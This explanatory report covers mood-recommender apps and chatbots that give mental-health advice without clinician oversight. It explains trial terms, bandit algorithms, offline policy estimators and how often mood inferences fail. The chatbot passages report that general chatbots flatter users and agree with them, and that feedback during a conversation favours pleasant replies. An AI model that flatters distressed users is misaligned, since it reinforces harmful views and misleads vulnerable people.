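# Software that suggests ways to feel better: the case for and against mood advice without a clinician

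## What is mood-improvement software, and what does "without clinical oversight" mean?

Mood-improvement software, or a mood recommender, suggests actions that might lift its user's mood. In a typical exchange, a user opens an app and rates their mood 3 out of 10. The app suggests a ten-minute walk, a breathing exercise or a call to a friend. The user takes the walk and then rates their mood 5. The app stores both ratings and may rank the walk higher next time. This happens without clinical oversight, meaning that no doctor, psychologist or nurse sees the ratings or chooses the suggestions.

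Psychologists distinguish moods from emotions, which matters for that slider. *A Survey of Affective Recommender Systems* (Hasan and Bunescu, 2025) follows the psychologist Klaus Scherer in defining an emotion as a short, intense response to something in particular, and a mood as a more diffuse state that lasts longer. A rating ten minutes after a walk may therefore reflect the brief pleasure of having gone outside more than the person's mood that week. The systems reviewed in the survey mostly detect people's feelings in order to pick better music, films or lessons, whereas a mood recommender tries to change the mood itself.

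### Four kinds of product

The simplest products combine a mood diary with a library of meditations, breathing exercises and short lessons that users can browse. Some add a recommender system, an algorithm that narrows a large set of choices to a few for one person. *Content Recommendation Systems in Web-Based Mental Health Care* points out that such self-guided material appears both in apps that anyone can download and on platforms that provide remote therapy, so one cannot tell from the library alone whether a clinician is involved. Some recommendations involve little calculation. In the study that *IntelliCare* reports, on a suite of small apps for depression and anxiety, a central app recommended the others at random. The developers hoped to base the recommendations on data from all users later.

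Activity recommenders borrow from behavioural activation, a treatment for depression in which the patient plans and carries out rewarding activities. The idea is that people with low mood withdraw from things they used to enjoy, lose the reward they gave, and sink further. Planned activity is supposed to break this cycle. The app keeps the planning and the rating afterwards, but leaves out the therapist who would help choose the activity and ask how it went.

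Wearables and phones can also make suggestions without being asked. *Recommender systems for mental health apps* (Valentine, D'Alfonso and Lederman, 2022) calls these "ecological momentary recommendations", meaning suggestions that fit the user's present situation and draw on sensor and usage data. In one of its examples, a phone is in use at 3 am, and its sensors show that the room is dark and the owner has been lying down since 10 pm. The app infers insomnia and offers a mindfulness exercise. (A parent feeding a baby in the dark could produce much the same data.) The paper's commercial example is Fitbit, whose app may recommend a mindfulness routine before bed to someone who sleeps less than they would like.

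General chatbots such as ChatGPT compose new advice in response to what the user describes, rather than choosing from a prewritten menu. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, warns in its November 2026 *Science & Tech Spotlight* that these chatbots tend to agree with users and flatter them, and so reinforce views that a counsellor might question. GAO distinguishes them from purpose-built chatbots, which developers design to teach about mental health, lead breathing exercises or support people between appointments. In a poll for the British charity Mental Health UK, 66% of people who had used a chatbot for their mental health named a general-purpose one, and 29% named a specialist one such as Wysa or Woebot (*Over one in three using AI Chatbots for mental health support*).

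### Degrees of clinical oversight

Clinical oversight means that a licensed professional assesses the user, checks the advice or monitors the results, and is accountable for them. Products can have more or less of it.

| Degree | What the clinician does | What happens to the Sunday-evening user |
|---|---|---|
| Approval | Reads every suggestion before the user does | The walk appears only after a clinician has agreed to it |
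| Monitoring | Sees this user's record and can step in | A run of 3s reaches someone who knows the user |
| Sample checks | Reviews a share of the advice afterwards | A clinician may spot a bad pattern across many users, but will probably never see this one |
| Help on request | Replies when the user asks | The user has to decide that a 3 is bad enough to ask |
| None | Nothing | The two numbers stay with the software and its maker |

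Moderated Online Social Therapy, a platform that youth mental health services in the Australian state of Victoria adopted during the COVID-19 pandemic, lets clinicians monitor its users. According to Valentine and colleagues, a young person's face-to-face clinician can see which therapy modules the person has finished, how they use the site and what its online clinicians have noted. Chatbots usually operate without this monitoring. Grando and Solomonides (2026), in *AI Chatbots for Mental Health*, include in their definition that such chatbots offer support "typically without real-time clinician involvement".

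Clinical input into a product's design is different from clinical oversight of its use. A psychologist may have carefully written and tested a breathing exercise without knowing who uses it. An app-store page that advertises development "with psychologists" therefore doesn't show how much oversight there is. *General-purpose AI as a source of mental health support amongst 24,000 adolescents* (Okechukwu, Bear and colleagues, 2026) found little clarity about what clinical input or supervision, if any, went into general chatbots.

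"Without clinical oversight" refers to the bottom row of the table. Adding a crisis-line number to the settings menu does little to move a product out of that row, because the person who answers does not know what the app has been advising.

### Wellness products and treatments

A maker that sells software as a treatment says it acts on an illness, and can expect to have to show that it does. A maker that sells a wellness product says only that it helps people relax, sleep or feel better in general, so the product usually falls outside medical-device rules. The same breathing exercise can appear in both, because the category depends on what the maker says the product is for. The UK's medicines and devices regulator, the MHRA, notes in *AI in Mental Health Airlock to support safe innovation* (2026) that some of the chatbots people use for support may have a medical purpose and come under device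 regulation, while others may not. In the United States, GAO reports, the Food and Drug Administration had authorised no chatbot for mental health care as of November 2026.

A product marketed for relaxation can easily have users with depression. The American Psychological Association's *APA Health Advisory on the Use of Generative AI Chatbots* (2025) describes millions of people with unmet mental health needs turning to general chatbots and wellness apps, for reasons that include loneliness, a shortage of providers and the cost of care without insurance.

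### How many people use it

The recent surveys count people who talk to AI chatbots about their mental health. They cover one of the four kinds of product and include conversations in which the chatbot made no suggestions.

GAO reports that nearly one-fifth of Americans aged 12 to 21 used chatbots for advice or help when feeling bad in 2025, a figure from the research organisation RAND. RAND's *Nearly 1 in 5 U.S. Adolescents and Young Adults Use AI Chatbots* (2026) describes a November 2025 survey of a nationally representative sample of 1,009 people. In it, 19.2% said they had used chatbots for advice or help "when feeling sad, angry, nervous or stressed", up from 13.1% a year earlier. About 43% of these users sought such advice at least monthly, and 63% had told nobody.

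In an English survey from the same year, Okechukwu and colleagues found that only 2.7% of 24,132 students had used a general chatbot for mental health support in the past year. Sampling error is too small to explain the gap between the two results, at about two and a half percentage points either way for a random sample of RAND's size. The groups and the questions differed. Dolan (2026) reports in *Few teens use AI chatbots for mental health support* that the English students were mainly in Oxfordshire and Liverpool, that the researchers recruited schools largely through local government and school networks, and that nearly 8,000 of the 32,102 students who consented stopped before reaching the question. Students answered by choosing from a list that ran from websites to clinical services. A teenager who asks ChatGPT what to do after a row with a friend might well answer yes to the American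 question and no to the English one.

The usual figure for use among British adults is 37%. The MHRA and the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence, which assesses treatments for the health service in England, cited it in November 2026. It matches Mental Health UK's poll of 2,000 people aged 16 and over, which the polling company Censuswide ran between 27 October and 3 November 2025. The poll asked about "mental health or wellbeing" and counted occasional use, both of which raise the figure. Use was 64% among people aged 25 to 34 and 15% among those aged 55 and over. The British Association for Counselling and Psychotherapy, whose members have a stake in the matter, reported in *Young people turning to AI as loneliness takes toll on mental health* that 46% of people aged 16 to 24 had used AI instead of speaking to a real person.

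A third much-quoted figure has a different base, adults who already use generative AI. Gawel (2026) reports it for the medical news site Healio in *One-third of users employ AI for mental health support*. The abstract of the study, *AI-Mediated Mental Health Support*, gives the figure as 29.3% of 584 such adults, and Avi Blizovsky (2026), writing for the Israeli science site Hayadan, says they were all in Israel. Because the figure leaves out people who use no AI tools, it cannot stand for adults in general.

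Bodner, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Barriers to understanding how many people use AI for mental health support*, found published estimates ranging from 3% to 70% of AI users. Their own approximation is 27%, and they doubt that anyone can do much better until researchers agree on what counts as mental health support. The finding that people in distress use chatbots this way more than others is better supported than any single percentage. In the Israeli sample, the share rose to 47.0% among those in severe distress, and distress was the main predictor of use. *Exploring Real-World Use of AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* reports shares of 24% and 35% in two surveys of about 1,800 US adults, and 49% in a survey of 499 adults with a past or present mental health condition. The samples came from different recruiters and dates, so the comparison is rough, but it fits the same pattern.

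### Terms for reading the trials

The Sunday-evening user's mood rating rose from 3 to 5, but the walk may not have caused this. People tend to open a mood app when they feel unusually low, and such moods often pass by themselves.

A **randomised trial** deals with this by assigning people at random to the product or to a comparison group. The groups then start out alike except for chance differences, so if the product group ends up better by more than chance would explain, the product is the likely cause. *Efficacy of a conversational AI agent for psychiatric symptoms* reports a trial in which researchers in Israel assigned distressed university students to twelve weeks with an AI platform, to face-to-face group therapy or to a waiting list.

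The comparison group in a trial is called the **control group**, and the choice of control determines what the trial can show. A waiting list shows whether people improve more with the product than they would by waiting, but it can make the product look better than it is, because people who expect help soon may put off helping themselves. An active control, such as another chatbot, is a harder test. In a pilot study of 185 adults, Kuta compared a purpose-built therapy chatbot with ordinary ChatGPT and with a group that only filled in questionnaires. If a chatbot did better than the questionnaire group but no better than ChatGPT, the trial would have detected no benefit from its special design.

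**Effect size**, written *d*, is the difference between the two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the scores are. By convention, a *d* of 0.2 is small. If scores follow a bell curve, it means that a randomly chosen user of the product does better than a randomly chosen member of the control group about 56 times in 100, compared with 50 if the product had no effect.

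The **PHQ-9** is a questionnaire with nine questions about symptoms of depression over the past two weeks. Each question is scored from 0 to 3, for a total between 0 and 27, and higher scores mean worse symptoms. Clinicians commonly read 10 as the start of moderate depression. The ninth question asks about thoughts of death or self-harm, so a high answer there needs a response whatever the total. If the scores in a trial have a spread of 5 points, an effect size of 0.2 equals one point on this scale, which is the change when one symptom, such as poor sleep, eases from "more than half the days" to "several days".

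### Advantages and ethical concerns

Valentine and colleagues listed their advantages and concerns before ChatGPT existed, arguing from theory and invented cases without a trial of their own. They expect a short list of relevant suggestions to be less tiring than a long menu, especially for people whose depression or anxiety makes it hard to concentrate. Accurate suggestions might also strengthen a "digital therapeutic alliance", the app's counterpart to the bond between therapist and client that reliably predicts improvement in therapy. Users can also see and act on their own sleep, heart-rate and movement data. The first concern is how to explain suggestions. Amazon can say that it recommends a book because the customer bought another, but a mental health suggestion may hint at a diagnosis, and a blunt explanation could frighten the user. Personalisation also reduces privacy, and crude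 personalisation can be dangerous. In one case, a phone detects that its owner has seen nobody for some time and suggests visiting a frequent contact, but the owner is avoiding that whole circle of friends to stay off drugs. Valentine and colleagues would have software withhold doubtful suggestions, even if it then misses some useful ones. The last concern is that users may want to erase their history, but a clinic that uses the app may have to keep it as a medical record. As a compromise, they propose a "detach switch" that preserves the record but stops it from shaping further recommendations.

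## How does the software choose what to suggest?

Most mood recommenders run the same loop. The software estimates the user's state, scores each action in a catalogue for that state, suggests the one with the highest score, records how it went and adjusts the scores. For the Sunday-evening user with a mood of 3, the state might be "low mood, at home, alone, 7 pm". The walk scores highest of forty activities because the user liked the last two walks, and the rating of 5 afterwards raises its score slightly for next Sunday. Products differ most in where the first scores come from and which result they record.

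### Estimating the user's state

The simplest method is to ask the user. Sahu, Sneh and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Receptivity to Adaptive Mental Health Interventions*, tested an app called LogMe on 70 students in India for two weeks. Every hour from 7 am to 8 pm, it prompted them to pick one of ten activities, such as attending a lecture or eating, and to say whether they were alone, with someone and talking, or with someone and not talking. This gives clear answers, but only when people respond. The students, who were volunteers in a short study, answered 8,162 prompts and missed 2,525.

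Sensors collect data without effort from the user. *Mobile Sensing and Support for People With Depression* describes an early depression app that drew on the time, the phone's location, walking, calls and phone use. Its developers had no user data at the start, so they wrote down assumptions about depressed people in general. For example, they counted more than 14 hours at home on a weekday as a lot, and less than 30 minutes of walking as little. They then set by hand how strongly each reading should count towards each suggestion. In a second phase, the app adjusted these assumptions to the person's own behaviour.

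Hours spent at home don't measure mood directly, and neither do heart rate or movement. To infer stress or anxiety from sensor data, developers usually train a model on questionnaires that people filled in while wearing the sensors, according to a survey of the field by Site and Lipping (2026), in *AI-Driven Analysis of the Effects of Recreational Activities to Well-Being*. At best, such a model predicts how the wearer would have answered the questionnaire.

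Text is the remaining source. A diary entry or chat message can reveal things that a slider or accelerometer doesn't record, such as what a bad mood is about.

### The catalogue

Unless the product is a free-form chatbot, somebody has written the list of possible suggestions in advance. The software can recommend only what is on the list, so clinicians most often have a say when it is being written. The LogMe researchers worked with psychiatrists and psychologists on 30 candidate suggestions, then cut them to 16 after asking 40 students which they would prefer. The final list includes neck rolls, listening to music, calling loved ones and scrolling through old photographs.

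Another 19 students judged whether each of the 16 suggestions was feasible during each of the ten activities. Only one thought a short walk was feasible during a lecture. The researchers dropped the 57 of 160 pairings that fewer than 40% of the students found feasible. A feasible suggestion can still be a bad one. Eighteen of the 19 students thought they could scroll through old photographs while relaxing, but doing so might upset someone whose mother died last month.

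Evensen, Suhara and colleagues (2019), in *Happiness Entailment*, add the rule that a suggestion should be "sustainable", meaning that it lifts mood in the short run and does no harm later, even when the user repeats it. Adopting a puppy or buying a car may well have made someone happy, but software should not suggest doing either again every week. Their hand-written list of 36 suggestions is limited to activities such as going for a swim, baking cookies or writing a thank-you card.

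### Scoring by resemblance

MUBS, a Danish smartphone app that applies behavioural activation for people with depressive symptoms, chooses from a catalogue of 384 pleasant activities. The user logs activities in the morning, afternoon and evening and gives each a thumbs-up or thumbs-down for pleasure. MUBS then makes content-based recommendations, suggesting activities with properties similar to those the user has liked. If the user liked dinner with a sister and a card game with neighbours, lunch with a colleague would move up the list. According to CARP, the research platform that supplies the app's sensor software, clinicians and four patients helped to design MUBS, and the designers meant it to work independently of the clinic.

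*MUBS* (Rohani, Quemada Lopategui and colleagues, 2020) describes the app's first feasibility study, which followed 17 patients with depression for eight weeks and found that MUBS gave them ideas and motivation for planning pleasant activities. *Benefits of Using Activity Recommender Technology for Self-management of Depressive Symptoms* (Rohani, Faurholt-Jepsen and colleagues) reports quantitative results from an eight-week feasibility study of the same system. A feasibility study tests whether people can and will use a product. It can't show that the recommended activities helped them more than activities picked at random from the catalogue would have.

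Recommending by resemblance also requires earlier ratings, but a new user has given none, and a depressed user may have few recent pleasures to rate. Engineers call the shortage of data on new users the cold-start problem. Khwaja, Ferrer and colleagues (2019), in *Aligning Daily Activities with Personality*, try to get round it with a personality questionnaire, on the premise that people are more satisfied with life when their daily activities suit their personality.

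The questionnaire gives each person a score from 10 to 50 on five traits, including extraversion. For two to three weeks, an app asks at five random times a day what the person is doing, and the researchers turn the answers into shares of time for 15 kinds of activity. They then estimate the personality those activities seem to express, starting each trait at the median score and moving it up or down using published correlations between activities and traits. The mismatch is the reported score minus the expressed score, divided by the reported score. Someone who reports 40 for extraversion but whose activities express 30 has a mismatch of 10/40, or 0.25.

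In a first group of 151 people, a classifier that used the five mismatches correctly identified whether someone's life satisfaction was above or below the median 70% of the time, compared with about half for guessing. Personality scores alone gave 57% and activities alone 52%. Using both without the mismatch calculation gave 61%, so the theory behind the mismatches improved on the raw data.

To turn this into advice, Khwaja and colleagues simulated many ways of dividing up a person's time and kept those the classifier linked with high satisfaction. This gave a "good" range for each of eight activities. They found the "bad" ranges the same way, using low satisfaction, then checked both sets on 256 people at a British university. All eight activities fell within the good ranges for 51% of satisfied people and within the bad ranges for 74% of dissatisfied people. Counting people with at least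 five activities in range raised the figures to 71% and 92%.

These percentages are hard to interpret because the results do not include how many dissatisfied people also fell within the good ranges. If the ranges are wide, nearly everyone will fall within them. The study also gave no one a recommendation. Khwaja and colleagues compared the ranges with what people were already doing, and contented people may go out more because they are contented.

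Evensen and colleagues' model reads a diary entry about a happy moment and scores how well a suggestion fits it. "Paint your nails" suits a person who was pleased with a haircut, but not one who was pleased to have finished painting the wall. Given one suitable and one unsuitable pairing of entry and suggestion, the model ranks the suitable one higher about 83% of the time. Paid online workers read the entries and judged which suggestions were suitable, and the researchers kept only pairings on which at least four of five workers agreed. The test therefore measures how well the model matches strangers' common sense, not whether a suggestion would make the diarist feel better.

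### Learning by trial: the contextual bandit

A contextual bandit is an algorithm that learns from what happens after each suggestion. At each turn it receives a context (the situation), picks one action from a fixed set and receives a reward. It aims to find a policy, a rule that assigns an action to each context, with the highest average reward. The name comes from "one-armed bandit", a term for a slot machine. Like a gambler facing a row of slot machines with unknown payouts, the algorithm must divide its turns between the option that has done best so far and options that might do better.

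*Exploring Personalized Health Support through Data-Driven, Theory-Guided LLMs* (2025) applies the method to sleep. The context is the time of day, the temperature and the weather, the actions include yoga, reading and going to the gym, and the reward is the sleep score from a device such as the Oura ring. The algorithm exploits what has worked but also explores, meaning that it sometimes recommends an activity with an uncertain record. Without exploration, it could keep recommending yoga because the user happened to sleep well after it once.

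LogMe balances the two with a common method called Thompson sampling. For each action in each context, the software keeps a range of plausible success rates. Suppose students who were relaxing have said yes to music 40 times out of 50 and to neck rolls 3 times out of 5. The plausible rates for music lie close to 80%, while those for neck rolls run from roughly 20% to 90%. At each prompt, the software draws one number at random from each range and shows the action with the highest draw. This is usually music, but occasionally it is neck rolls, and the student's answer then narrows the range for neck rolls. As a result, the software tries uncertain options fairly often and clearly poor ones rarely.

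*Personalizing a mental health texting intervention using reinforcement learning* (Arévalo Avalos, Rosales and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a learning algorithm chooses tips better than random selection does. The trial used StayWell, a 60-day American text-message programme, and analysed 1,121 adults randomised to three groups. One group received a daily tip chosen by the algorithm, another a daily tip chosen at random, and the third no tips. Everyone received a daily text asking them to rate their mood from 1 to 9. The algorithm fitted a separate statistical model for each person, using information such as the day of the week, the past week's average mood and the kind of tip sent last. Each morning it updated the model and chose one of six categories of tip, or no tip, and a time to send it, with the aim of raising the next rating.

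Depression scores fell in all three groups, by 3.1 points with the algorithm, 2.5 with random tips and 2.7 with the mood question alone. The scale was a 24-point version of the PHQ-9 that leaves out the self-harm question. Chance could easily explain the differences between groups. Among people with milder symptoms, the algorithm beat random tips by about 1.2 points, but the researchers looked for that result only after the main comparison showed no clear difference.

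Results from the group that got random tips suggest why. Because these tips were assigned by chance each day, *Personalizing digital mental health* (Figueroa, Xu and colleagues, 2026) could compare the ratings that followed each category with those on days without a tip. No category raised the rating three hours later by more than 0.06 points on average, while ratings had a standard deviation of 1.92. By the usual rule of thumb, reliably detecting an effect that small would take roughly 20,000 ratings with a tip and as many without. If one person's ratings varied only half as much, it would still take about 5,000 of each, but a participant received each category only about eight times.

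Averages can hide larger effects in some people, which personalisation is meant to find. Figueroa and colleagues found that tips on building mastery and on relationships were followed by better ratings when people in poor or fair health received them in the morning. An algorithm that pools data across users might learn this pattern, but one that starts afresh with each person would not have enough days to do so. Arévalo Avalos and colleagues suggest pooling.

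Software can also fail to run as designed without its users noticing. A coding error led the researchers to drop 97 people from the algorithm's group. *A Text Messaging Intervention (StayWell at Home) to Counteract Depression and Anxiety* reports an earlier trial in which another error kept the learning algorithm from ever choosing a message, so every participant got random ones.

### Learning from old records

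Trial and error on distressed people is slow and may be unethical, so developers would like to learn from existing records before they launch. Ameko, Boukhechba and colleagues (2020), in *Offline Contextual Multi-armed Bandits for Mobile Health Interventions*, tried this for emotion regulation, the things people do to change how they feel. They recruited 114 adults with marked social anxiety and analysed data from 110. For five weeks, a phone app that gave no advice asked participants six times a day where they were, whom they were with, whether they had tried to change their feelings, how, and how well it had worked on a scale from 0 to 10.

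The researchers kept the ten most common healthy strategies, including seeking comfort, eating, doing something fun with others, watching TV, accepting the feelings and tackling the problem. They used 40 variables as context, some from the survey and some from the phone's motion sensor. The reward was 1 if the person rated the strategy above the average of everyone's ratings, and 0 otherwise. People often used several strategies at once, so the researchers split those reports into separate records and gave each strategy the full rating. If someone ate a biscuit and phoned a friend, both strategies would get the same rating, even if only the call helped.

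Two problems make it hard to learn a good policy from such records. Each record contains the result of only the strategy the person used, not the other nine. The reasons people choose a strategy may also affect how they feel afterwards. The study compares three estimators, which are methods for estimating the reward a different choice would have led to. In the table, *r* is the recorded reward, *m* is the reward that a statistical model predicts for an action in that context, and *p*, the propensity, is the probability that people in that context choose that action.

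| Estimator | An action's score on one occasion | What it corrects | When it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct method | *m* | Fills in a reward for actions the person did not take | The prediction model is wrong |
| Inverse propensity weighting | *r* ÷ *p* if the person took the action, 0 if not | Gives more weight to choices that were rare in that context, so that habits do not tilt the comparison | *p* is wrong, or so small that a few records swamp the rest |
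| Doubly robust | *m* + (*r* − *m*) ÷ *p* if the person took the action, *m* if not | Uses the prediction's weighted errors to repair the prediction | *m* and *p* are both wrong |

The value of a policy is the average score of the actions it would choose. In an invented example of how the estimators work, a user keeps a diary for 100 days, recording whether they saw friends and whether they felt better afterwards.

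| | Saw friends | Felt better | Stayed alone | Felt better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 good days | 48 | 36 (75%) | 12 | 9 (75%) |
| 40 bad days | 8 | 2 (25%) | 32 | 8 (25%) |
| All 100 days | 56 | 38 (68%) | 44 | 17 (39%) |

Seeing friends made no difference to whether the user felt better. On good days the user felt better 75% of the time with or without friends, and on bad days 25% of the time either way. The bottom row shows 68% with friends and 39% without because the user saw friends mostly on good days, which tend to end well anyway. Statisticians call this confounding, and here the kind of day is the confounder.

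Inverse propensity weighting removes this bias by dividing each success by its propensity, the share of similar days on which the user made the same choice. The user saw friends on 48 of 60 good days, a propensity of 0.8, and on 8 of 40 bad days, a propensity of 0.2. A success with friends counts 1/0.8 = 1.25 times on a good day and 1/0.2 = 5 times on a bad day. The weighted total is 36/0.8 + 2/0.2 = 45 + 10 = 55 successes in 100 days. For staying alone, the propensities are 0.2 on good days and 0.8 on bad days, and the total is 9/0.2 + 8/0.8 = 45 + 10 = 55. Both choices have an estimated success rate of 55%.

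The direct method gets the same answer by predicting 75% for good days and 25% for bad ones and averaging over the 60 good days and 40 bad ones. The doubly robust estimator gets the same answer even when the prediction is wrong. Suppose the model predicts 68% for friends on every day. That is too low for good days and too high for bad ones. The bad-day errors get more weight, so the correction is about minus 13 points, which brings the estimate back to 55%. If the prediction is right and the propensities are wrong, the errors average zero within each kind of day, and the estimate stays at 55%.

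All of these methods require a record of which days were good. Without one, the app has a single propensity for each choice, 56 days out of 100 for seeing friends and 44 out of 100 for staying alone. The weighted figures are then 38/0.56 = 68 and 17/0.44 = 39, the same misleading rates as at the start. The direct method gives the same two numbers, and the doubly robust estimator cannot correct them. A thousand days of the same diary would produce the same mistake with greater confidence.

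Ameko and colleagues list contexts including company, place, movement, social anxiety and how much the person wanted to change their feelings, but no rating of how bad the person felt beforehand. The wish for change may partly reflect how bad they felt. If people tackle a problem when they are only mildly upset, and turn to the television when they feel dreadful, tackling problems will look more effective than it is.

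In their test, the doubly robust policy earned an average reward of 11.48, against 8.25 for the participants' own choices and 8.24 for choosing at random. The researchers do not explain this scale, and because the reward is 0 or 1, a true average cannot exceed 1. Only the ratio is useful, and it puts the policy 39% ahead of the participants' choices. When the researchers capped the weights so that no record could count more than 20 times, that lead shrank to 16% and was no longer statistically significant, which suggests that a small number of rare choices produced much of the advantage. The participants did no better than a random pick from the ten. If that holds up, there is room for advice to help, although the policy and its test both come from the same records.

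### What counts as success

The software can only raise the number it receives, and developers have chosen very different numbers.

| System | What earns a reward | How a poor suggestion could still score well |
|---|---|---|
| LogMe | "Yes" to "Will you perform the given task at this moment?" | It is easy to agree to |
| MUBS | A thumbs-up for pleasure | It is pleasant but changes nothing else |
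| StayWell | A high mood rating three hours after the tip | The lift is gone by bedtime |
| Ameko and colleagues' policy | An effectiveness rating above everyone's average | It brings relief now and trouble later |

LogMe is the clearest case, because the response "Yes, but not feasible right now" earned half a point and the researchers told the students that they did not have to do the task at all. LogMe learned which suggestions people would agree to. This is useful, since advice that nobody takes cannot work, but it is not evidence that anyone felt better.

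Converting a 0-to-10 rating to 0 or 1 also loses information. If the cutoff is the average rating, say 6, a person who usually gives 4s earns hardly any rewards and a person who usually gives 8s earns them nearly every time, whatever they do. The reward then partly measures how people use the scale.

A harder problem is that a contextual bandit treats each occasion as independent, assuming that today's action has no effect on tomorrow's situation. Ameko and colleagues point out that, for someone anxious about an assignment, watching television may bring half an hour of relief but make the next day worse, while starting the work feels worse now but better the next day. If the reward is measured within that half-hour, the software will favour television.

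Social anxiety makes the trap worse, because avoiding a feared situation brings immediate relief and keeps the fear alive. Suppose a user who dreads parties rates every evening at home 6. The first party they attend rates a 3, and each one after that a point higher until the ratings settle at 8. Over ten invitations, going every time totals 65 points and staying at home totals 60. But a bandit that tries parties only twice gets a 3 and a 4 against a steady 6, and learns to recommend staying at home. It would learn this faster for the people who most need the opposite advice. In *A machine learning web application for screening social anxiety disorder*, people with the disorder were more likely than others to respond to social situations with avoidance and suppression, so records of their behaviour will contain plenty of both.

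A slower reward, such as a PHQ-9 score every two weeks, would catch some of this. But it would give the algorithm about four scores in 60 days, with no indication of which of the many suggestions in between had affected them. Algorithms that model how one action changes the next situation need even more data. Developers therefore tend to deal with delayed harm by limiting what goes in the catalogue. Evensen and colleagues' sustainability rule does this, and Ameko and colleagues left out alcohol and drugs for the same reason. They reasonably kept distraction and television, since both are often harmless. Whether these are rest or avoidance depends on what the person is putting off, which none of the 40 variables records.

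### How chatbots differ

A general chatbot's language model composes each reply word by word from the conversation so far, rather than choosing from a catalogue. It can therefore fit advice to a situation that no designer foresaw, such as having twenty minutes to spare before visiting a sister in hospital. But no psychologist can review the suggestions in advance, and the software has no fixed items whose results it could average, because the same advice might be worded as "take a stroll round the block" in one conversation and "get some air before you go in" in another. Usually there is also no record of whether the user followed the advice or how they felt afterwards.

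Chatbot developers mostly receive feedback about the conversation, such as a thumbs-up, a complaint or a further message. People give this feedback before the advice has had time to work. It favours replies that are pleasant to read, which is consistent with the US Government Accountability Office's warning that these systems flatter their users.

Some designs restore part of the feedback loop. In *Tailored Behavior-Change Messaging for Physical Activity* (2025), a contextual bandit picks the type of message and a language model writes the words, so the software can still learn which type works. *From Momentary Emotion Inference to Sustained Emotion Support* (2026) evaluates a companion chatbot that chooses among four kinds of strategy: changing the situation (such as starting with the easiest part of a task), rethinking it, shifting attention and calming the body. Average mood gains within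 a session ranged from 0.37 points for shifting attention to 0.67 for changing the situation, but the differences between strategies could be due to chance.

That result may mean that the choice of strategy hardly matters, or that the chatbot used each strategy where it worked best, which would also even out the gains. Only randomly assigning strategies could show which explanation is right. *PAIR* (2026), which reports the same test statistic and appears to describe the same study, adds that six participants noticed a recurring pool of suggestions, so letting a chatbot compose suggestions freely does not guarantee variety.

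Flourish, a wellbeing app for students, combines a chatbot with a prepared library of activities. In *AI for Proactive Mental Health*, Cachia, Zhao and colleagues (2026) describe the app's design and their randomised trial of it with 486 undergraduates. Two of them work for the company that makes it and a third holds shares in it. The user begins with a short emotional check-in and then talks to the chatbot, Sunnie, which at the time of the trial ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini with instructions that psychologists had written. A language model then recommends an activity from the library based on the user's moods, circumstances and past use of the app. It might be "Three Good Things", a guided chat, or "Breathing with Sunnie", which has music, animation and a timer. Finishing the activity earns a badge and extends a streak, a running count of the user's activity. Once a week the app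 summarises the user's moods in a report.

The badge rewards the user, whereas a bandit's reward goes to the algorithm and changes what it suggests next. In Flourish, users' ratings of conversations adjust Sunnie's style to each person, and automated assessments of mental health risk go to human reviewers. Trained staff, supervised by a clinical psychologist, also read conversations that the software has flagged, so the app has some clinical oversight after the fact. Cachia and colleagues describe no score for whether an activity improved the user's mood. The recommending model does receive later check-ins, and may or may not detect a pattern in them. A student who did the breathing exercise every day for a month and felt no better would have a month-long streak, and no rule in the published design would move the exercise down the list.

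## How often are its readings of mood and its advice wrong?

A mood recommender can go wrong in three ways. It can misread the user's state, for example by mistaking the effects of climbing stairs for stress. It can read the state correctly but pick an action that doesn't help this person. A chatbot can also write advice that is bad in itself. Researchers test for these errors separately and have the most evidence on misreading.

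### Misreading the user's mood

An app doesn't have to guess a user's mood if the user enters a rating, but a phone or watch can also infer mood from heart rate, sleep, movement and phone use. How accurate these guesses appear depends heavily on which data researchers hold back for testing. In *Monitoring and Prediction of Mood in Elderly People during Daily Life Activities* (2026), researchers fitted a separate model to each participant. The best model classified mood correctly 90% of the time when tested on a random quarter of that person's data, but less than 40% of the time when tested on one whole day that had been held back.

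This is probably because moods and heart rates change slowly. A model trained on readings from 2 pm and 4 pm on Tuesday can get 3 pm right by copying them. An app in use must always predict moods for days that were not in its training data, and at first for a person who was not in it either.

Researchers who test models on new people usually report a figure called AUROC. For stress, this is the chance that the model gives a higher stress score to a randomly chosen moment when somebody reported high stress than to one when somebody reported low stress. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. In *EmoPhone*, Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) collected phone and Fitbit data from 282 students at a South Korean university in 2020, 2021 and 2022, along with 53,139 short reports of how the students felt at that moment. The models classified each rating as high or low.

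| Whom the models were tested on | Stress | Pleasantness of mood | Average of four ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same students, on later days | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Other students in the same year | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.57 |
| Students in a different year | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.54 |

These are the best scores from the many models Zhang and colleagues tried, so a typical model would do a little worse. The bottom row reflects several changes at once, because the devices, questionnaires and students all differed from year to year.

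*Detecting momentary reward and affect with real-time passive digital sensor data* (Akre-Bhide, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) reports much the same result for depressed adults with an Apple Watch. The researchers built models on data from 195 people and tested them on 50 others, who answered 15 questions about how they felt at that moment. The models beat chance on 12 of the 15. AUROC, where 0.5 is chance, was 0.59 for feeling energetic, 0.57 for sad and 0.51 for happy. It rose to 0.71 for sadness when the researchers kept only the clearest answers, "not at all" and "extremely". The sensors do detect some signal, but most moments lie between those extremes. The models did better for men than for women on seven of the nine feelings, and for people who had the most trouble feeling pleasure, predictions of a sense of meaning tended to be the reverse of what they reported.

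As a rough calculation, suppose a user's mood is low a fifth of the time, and an app sends suggestions at the fifth of moments it scores lowest. If the scores follow bell curves, an AUROC of 0.57 means that about 26 in 100 suggestions reach the user at a low moment, compared with 20 in 100 if the app sent them at random.

Models that predict mood have long been less accurate on new people. Akre-Bhide and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Taylor and colleagues in which accuracy fell from 78.7% to 59.4% when the models had no earlier data from the person. Müller and colleagues found that predictions of depression from location data were much worse in a large, varied sample than in a small group of students. The GLOBEM researchers, who compiled several years of phone and wearable data from students, likewise found large gaps in performance between testing within one dataset and testing across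 datasets. Models can also score well by telling groups of people apart instead of detecting depression. *Using wearable data to detect depression severity across clinical and non-clinical samples* combined data from outpatients and students, and its models relied heavily on differences between the two groups.

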